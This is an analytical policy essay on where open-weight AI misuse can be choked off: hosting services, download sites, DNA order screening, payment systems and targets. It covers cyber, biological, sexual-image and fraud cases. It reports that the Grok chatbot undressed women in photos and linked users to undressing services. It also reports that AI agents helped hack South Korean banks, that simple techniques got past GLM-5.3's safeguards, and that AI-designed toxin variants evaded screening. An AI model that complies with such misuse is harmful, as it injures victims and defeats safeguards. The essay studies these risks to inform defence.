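The European ban had little visible effect at first. Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026) reports an audit in which nine of the ten most popular sites were still reachable from at least two EU countries. Regulators had barely had time to act, so it is far too early to call the ban a failure. The audit also found that six of the ten sites fully undressed a test image, an AI-generated picture of a woman, for free. Payment firms can stop these free images only by making a site so unprofitable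 that its owner no longer offers them.

### Companies that run open models for others

Many people use open models without downloading them, by paying a hosting company per token. This is called hosted inference. Customers can share a copy of a popular model with other customers or pay more for dedicated machines. Many hosts will also run a model the customer has altered on those dedicated machines.

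Most users of large models have a strong financial reason to use a hosted service. In early 2025, according to Solaiman and colleagues, a customer paid about $16 for a million tokens of output from Llama 3.1 405B. The chips needed to run it privately cost $200,000, which would have bought 12.5 billion tokens, enough for someone generating a million a day for 34 years. Hosting saves little when a model fits on a gaming card the user already owns. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and altering them takes so much computing power and skill.

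Hosts have so far made little use of their position. They typically ask a new customer for an email address and a way to pay, and their terms forbid illegal use. Some offer a separate model that screens requests, such as Meta's Llama Guard, but the customer has to switch it on. Privacy is also a selling point. In 2025 Fireworks and OpenRouter, the marketplace that passes requests to hosts, said that by default they did not store what customers wrote to open models. OpenRouter also accepted cryptocurrency.

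Nobody knows what share of open-model use passes through hosts. Even the token counts for Fireworks and OpenRouter can't be added without counting some requests twice, because OpenRouter sends requests to other companies' servers.

Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, is a closed model and the best example of what a host can do when it tries. In late 2025 and early 2026, users asked it to undress women in photographs that other people had posted. Its maker, xAI, limited image editing to paying users on 9 January and added safeguards against undressing on 14 January. ISD counted more than 428,000 posts asking Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance between November and the end of March, most of them from late December to 11 January. It counted about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March, and by then Grok appeared to have stopped complying.

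Some of that decline would have happened anyway as press attention faded, but a change on one company's servers applied to every user at once. The change didn't end demand, as Patane found users asking Grok which app was best for altering such pictures and Grok replying with links to undressing services.

A company that hosts open models could likewise screen requests to the models it offers and test a customer's altered model before agreeing to run it. But the customer could then switch to a less careful host much more easily than a spammer could find a new bank. Rules would therefore have to cover most large hosts to have much effect, and would work best for models too big to run at home.

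### People who need no company

Pressure on companies doesn't reach someone who makes images privately. Users of the message board 4chan follow a guide, download an open model, run it on their own computers and post the results on anonymous sites.

People without the skill to do this can ask someone else. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) identifies 61 active providers on 4chan who make such images for others, mainly with the open models Stable Diffusion and Wan. Some do it for money, but others do it for the group's admiration, and closing a card account doesn't remove that motive. The providers also teach newcomers to make the images themselves. A user who loses access to a paid site can therefore get the same image free from a stranger, though only by showing the victim's photograph to a crowd.

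Commercial sites still reach far more people than 4chan. The sites get 40 million visitors a month, while ISD collected about 7,600 relevant 4chan posts over roughly three months. Visits and posts aren't directly comparable, and one volunteer can make many images, but the gap is so wide that closing the sites would probably reduce the number of victims even if some customers moved to 4chan. A schoolboy who would use a website on impulse may not join a message board and wait for an answer.

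Fraud and poisoning need no paying customers at all, so pressure on payment firms, advertisers and app stores would do even less against them.

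## How far the chokepoints would limit each kind of misuse

People who misuse an open model nearly always need something besides its weights. A hacker needs a vulnerable target, a poisoner needs chemicals, and a fraudster needs a way to receive the victim's money. How much each chokepoint limits misuse therefore depends on the crime and on how much time and money the misuser will spend.

### The South Korean bank intrusions

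In late September and early October 2026, hackers broke into South Korean banks and other financial companies. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) describes the attacks as the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector. By 14 October, regulators had counted 16 affected firms and about 100,000 exposed records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). The records included names and resident registration numbers, but regulators found no evidence that account or card numbers had leaked.

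The American security company CrowdStrike found servers linked to the campaign and published its findings in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). The attacker had used ARTEX, a free Chinese-made tool for penetration testing, which means trying to break into a network to find its weaknesses. ARTEX has no language model of its own, so it has to connect to an outside one. Coker's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) reports that the attacker mainly used DeepSeek v4.1-flash, and also used Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 through Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. The attacker asked Claude for help finding groups that trade in stolen Korean data.

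DeepSeek and Zhipu publish their weights, but Grok and Claude are closed, so the misuse involved closed models as well as open ones. S2W, a South Korean security company, found that one server used in the attacks had run ARTEX alongside a relay program for reaching AI models (김 and 최, 2026, *금융권 해킹 연루 AI 도구, 수백 대 서버서 포착…해커 신원 추적(종합)*). That suggests even the requests to open models may have gone to a hosted service, which could in principle have noticed them. But legitimate testers send similar requests, and S2W counted hundreds of servers around the world running ARTEX.

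CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence that the attacker is a Chinese speaker who wanted money. In one Claude Code session, the user asked for a CV and supplied the details of a 26-year-old in Guangdong province. Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026) reports that a man who answered a call to a phone number in CrowdStrike's report said he knew nothing about the matter.

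The experts also differ on how much the AI did. In *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* (Moon, 2026), Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike was asked what AI had enabled this relatively unskilled attacker to accomplish, and answered "All of it". S2W said only an official investigation could establish whether AI had carried out the data theft itself. Meyers also blamed poor basic security. The attacker got in through supporting systems, such as a loan enquiry service for brokers, rather than the core banking systems.

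### Tests of Zhipu's GLM-5.3

Zhipu delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks in August because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then published them under the MIT licence, which places almost no limits on use.

Four organisations have since tested its hacking ability:

- The US government's CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet in September.
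- Anthropic found that it could build complete attacks without human help. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*.
- The security company Irregular gave it 13 simulated attacks with several stages each. It completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).
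- Japan's AI safety institute found that it was more than twice as good as the previous GLM model at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

The House committees cited Anthropic's comparison with Mythos Preview, and Anthropic is an American developer that competes with Zhipu. But the two government tests support Anthropic's view that GLM-5.3 is a large step for open models.

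Irregular's result is harder to interpret. Ten of the 13 attacks never succeeded, and the other three, completed "at least once", may still have failed most of the time. Long attacks were also a relative weakness of the earlier GLM-5.2. UK AISI found that it matched a closed model from February on narrow tasks but only one from the previous November on longer simulated attacks. However, a criminal can keep trying, and an agent that succeeds one time in ten has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts, unless the failures alert someone first.

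Zhipu's restraint alone would have achieved little more than a delay. Kimi K3's weights had been public since July, and CAISI found that K3 outperformed GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open model at cyber tasks in June. *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers that produce powerful open-weight systems.

### What a hacker still needs

A cyberattack requires no material that a supplier could refuse to sell. A hacker needs a computer, an internet connection and enough computing power to run the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives GLM-5.3's size as 320 billion weights, while eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) gives 700 billion for the base model. At 4 bits each, the weights would take up 160 or 350 GB, which is too much for a gaming card but would fit on a rented server with eight data-centre chips.

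Some attackers may already be avoiding hosted models. Genians, a South Korean security company, found signs that Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group, has experimented with language models on its own machines, where no hosting company can monitor their use.

The threat of punishment is weak too. South Korean financial firms reported 18 suspected overseas hacking attacks from 2024 to early October 2026, and investigators identified the attackers in only two, according to The Korea Times' *Attackers unidentified in most hacking attacks on financial firms* (2026).

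The remaining chokepoint is the target. Every attack has to reach one, so *s* is 1 there, but the targets have thousands of owners, and each must do its own repairs. South Korean regulators inspected 555 financial firms and found deficiencies at 130 of them, including missing security updates and a lack of round-the-clock monitoring.

Faster patching helps most against attacks built from published fixes, like those in Epoch AI's Firefox test. Suppose an attacker needs one day to turn a fix into a working attack. A company that installs the fix in ten days instead of 60 reduces its exposure from 59 days to nine, an 85% cut, without any control over the model.

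Patching would not have stopped everything in South Korea. S2W thinks the attacker exploited a service that checked whether users had logged in but not whether they were allowed to see a particular customer's record. If the bank had written that service itself, no supplier would have issued a fix, and the bank would have had to find the mistake by testing.

AI can help defenders. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave vetted defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and the project found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, though someone still has to repair them. South Korean authorities are considering looser rules on separating banks' networks from the internet so that banks can use more AI in their defences (Lee, 2026, *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*). A bank could also run an open model inside its separated network, which is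 one reason restrictions on open weights could hurt defenders.

### Biological and chemical weapons

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the most dangerous version they could. They fine-tuned the model on biological tasks, let it search the web, and compared it with OpenAI's closed models and other developers' open ones (Wallace et al., *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

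Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that textbooks leave out. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 did about as well. The best models came within five points of the researchers' estimate of how human experts would score.

In Zhang's summary, the release could add new biological capabilities. Wallace and colleagues thought the addition would be small. Their altered model was only slightly better than existing open models and generally did worse than OpenAI's closed o3, which was itself below the company's threshold for high biological risk. So *r* was already high, because anyone refused gpt-oss could have used a model nearly as good.

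Answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices tried laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Some could use AI models, while the others had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual steps, so the trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

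Models have improved a great deal since that trial. In February 2026, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Kimi K3.1 Pro trails the best closed models by only about three months, so anyone can now download a model that is probably more capable overall than Opus 4.6. It might be weaker in biology, particularly if Moonshot filtered its training data, but good scores on general tests don't show that it is.

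The physical work is still a serious obstacle. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo underground in 1995, had trained chemists, plenty of money and its own production plant, but its sarin was impure and its method of spreading it was crude. The attack killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands, and purer sarin could have killed far more. An AI model might help such a group correct its mistakes, but the group would still need the chemicals.

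Sellers can refuse suspicious orders, but a small group planning one attack needs far smaller amounts of chemicals than the drug trade does and may have to buy only once. Some poisons also come from ordinary products that no control list could cover without disrupting normal trade.

### Screening DNA orders

Many biological projects involve a step that resembles buying a precursor. Laboratories order custom DNA from specialised companies, which make it from a sequence the customer sends as text. A company that screens its orders makes two checks:

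1. Software compares the sequence with a database of genes from dangerous organisms and toxins. A close match goes to a specialist, who decides whether it matters, since many harmless organisms share genes with dangerous ones.
2. The company checks who the customer is, where they work and whether they have a good reason to want that sequence.

The second check matters because a vaccine laboratory may need exactly the sequence that an attacker would want.

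Most screening of DNA orders began voluntarily. An American framework from 2024 would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screened. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. At the start of 2026, no federal law required every DNA company to screen its orders. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, which needs approval from the European Parliament and national governments.

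The International Gene Synthesis Consortium is an industry group whose companies agree to screen orders. Its members have estimated that they hold about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. That suggests *s* is high, but *d* can be much lower. In an authorised test in 2023, researchers at MIT ordered pieces of a dangerous virus from 38 companies, and 36 shipped the order.

AI may make toxins harder for screening programs to recognize. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that it had used protein-design software to produce altered versions of known toxins, and that screening programs missed many of them. After their makers updated them, the programs caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The team ran these tests on computers and did not make the toxins. As with printed guns, the database needs regular updates.

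Other gaps have little to do with software. A customer refused by a careful company can try a careless one, and neither can see what the customer has ordered elsewhere. Some laboratories can make DNA with their own machines. A group might also take an organism from nature or steal one from a laboratory, and screening DNA orders does nothing to prevent chemical weapons. Compulsory screening with shared records of refused orders would narrow the first gap by lowering *r*, whichever AI model the customer had used.

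### Sexual images of real people

Making a fake sexual image needs no material except a photograph. Controls on undressing apps reach casual users but not people who make images privately, so what happens after someone makes an image also matters.

Much of the harm comes when other people see the image, and spreading it widely usually requires a platform. The Take It Down Act's removal duty has applied to American platforms since May 2026. Platforms can also compare new uploads with hashes of images that victims have reported. StopNCII, a service run by a British charity, lets an adult create the hash on their own device, so the image never leaves the device.

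Platforms can recognise copies of a reported image more easily than download sites can recognise altered model weights, because people who share an image usually want it to look the same, and matching software can tolerate small changes such as resizing. But matching only works after someone has reported the image, and the victim must first know that it exists. A schoolboy who sends a new image to his class in an encrypted group chat may do most of the damage before any company can act.

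Blackmailers may never publish the image, but they still have to contact the victim and collect the money, which gives messaging companies and banks a chance to stop them. Sexual images of children are illegal to make or possess in many countries, so police who find them can act even if nobody has shared them.

### Fraud

Most fraud ends with a payment, but little of it needs an especially capable model. In a 2024 study by Heiding and colleagues, 54% of people clicked a link in a personalised email written entirely by AI, the same rate as for emails written by human experts. For a generic message, the rate was 12%. The study had only 101 participants. It used closed models that are now old, and today's small open models can presumably write such emails too. AI mainly helps fraudsters by letting one person write individually to thousands of people.

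The FBI's report on internet crime in 2025 counted more than 22,000 complaints involving AI, with losses of roughly $890 million, or about 4% of the nearly $21 billion that victims reported losing in total. The true share could be much higher, because many victims can't tell whether a criminal used AI. The figures also don't separate open models from closed ones.

CrowdStrike (2026) reports that groups linked to North Korea stole billions of dollars in digital assets in 2025 and used AI in their deceptions. According to Cyber Daily, one of them, Stardust Chollima, tripled the pace of its operations with the help of fake recruiters and AI-generated video meetings. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, and nobody has shown how much the groups would have stolen without AI.

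Screening requests to a model does little here. A request for a polite email about an overdue invoice looks the same from an accountant and a thief, so *d* is low even at a careful hosting company. A bank can see more useful signs, such as a new recipient, an unusual amount or an account that forwards money as soon as it arrives. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to criminals after a video call with fake versions of colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers, and a bank could have questioned each one.

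After a victim has sent money, the chance of stopping it depends partly on how quickly they report the fraud. In 2024 the FBI asked banks to stop payments in about 3,000 cases involving $848 million, and the banks froze two-thirds of the money. Victims had reported these cases quickly, so the rate for all fraud would be much lower. Criminals who take cryptocurrency avoid many of these checks, though they may still need an exchange to turn it into ordinary money.

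Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most people tricked into sending a domestic transfer, up to £85,000 a claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, so the criminal's bank also has a reason to look for suspicious accounts. Losses to such scams still rose by 12% in the first half of 2025 from a year earlier, although the number of cases fell, according to UK Finance, the banks' trade body.

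### Misuse against chokepoint

The table rates how much of each kind of misuse each control would prevent if governments enforced it competently and used no other control. Each cell gives ratings for casual, commercial and determined misusers, in that order. Casual misusers act on impulse or curiosity, commercial ones want a regular income, and determined ones will spend months and a lot of money. "High" means the control would prevent more than half of attempts, "medium" between a tenth and a half, and "low" less than a tenth. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence so far, not measurements.

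| Chokepoint | Cyberattack | Biological and chemical weapons | Sexual images of real people | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Medium / medium / low. *r* stays low only until a rival publishes; determined hackers can also misuse closed models | Medium / medium / low. Capable models are already public, so *r* is high for skilled groups | Low / low / low. Good image models are already public (high *r*) | Low / low / low. Older models write well enough (high *r*) |
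| Download site | Medium / low / low. Casual users need an easy source; others find a copy (high *r*) | Low / low / low. Any surviving copy will do (high *r*) | Medium / low / low. Removing ready-made models stops some impulse users; others save copies (high *r*) | Low / low / low. Ordinary models are enough, so there is little to detect (low *d*) |
| Computing power | Low / low / low. Few attacks need enough chips to stand out (low *s*) | Low / low / low. A few answers need little computing (low *s*) | Low / low / low. A gaming PC is enough (low *s*) | Low / low / low. Small models are enough (low *s*) |
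| Payment and hosted service | Medium / low / low. Many use hosts, but attacks resemble security tests (low *d*) | Medium / low / low. Hosts can refuse novices; others run a private copy (low *s*) | High / medium / low. Most casual users need a public service (high *s*) | Low / low / low. Requests look harmless (low *d*) |
| Physical material | None. *s* = 0 | High / medium / medium. Nearly everyone needs materials (high *s*), but checks miss some orders (*d*) | None. *s* = 0 | None in most cases. *s* is close to 0 |
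| Final target | High / medium / low. Every attack needs a target (*s* = 1), but many owners are slow to repair weaknesses (*d*) | Low / low / low. Protection is slow to build and often comes after exposure (low *d*) | Medium / medium / low. Platforms see public posts but not private copies (*s*) | High / medium / medium. Money has to move (high *s*), but victims often approve the payment (*d*) |

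The ratings for release assume that the other leading developers also withhold their models. If even one publishes a comparable model, most of the "medium" ratings in that row become "low". "Commercial" is an awkward category for weapons, where it means someone who makes poisons for sale. The payment row covers what misusers pay for AI services, while the money they take from victims comes under the final target.

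A control on materials can prevent more misuse than a control on files because the people it blocks have more trouble finding another source. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 80 of every 100 determined attempts at a biological weapon require a DNA order from a company that screens, that screening catches 70% of those orders, and that 30% of the people it stops get the material another way. Screening would prevent 39 of the 100 attempts (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7). Now suppose that 50 of every 100 determined hackers look for an altered model on a large download site, that the site blocks 80% of them, and that 90% of those blocked find a copy elsewhere. The site would block a larger share of the people who come to it than screening does, but it would prevent only four of the 100 attacks (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1).

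Perfect detection would raise the number of biological attempts stopped to 56 in 100, and the number of cyberattacks stopped to only five in 100. But the 44 remaining biological attempts could do far more harm than the 95 remaining cyberattacks.
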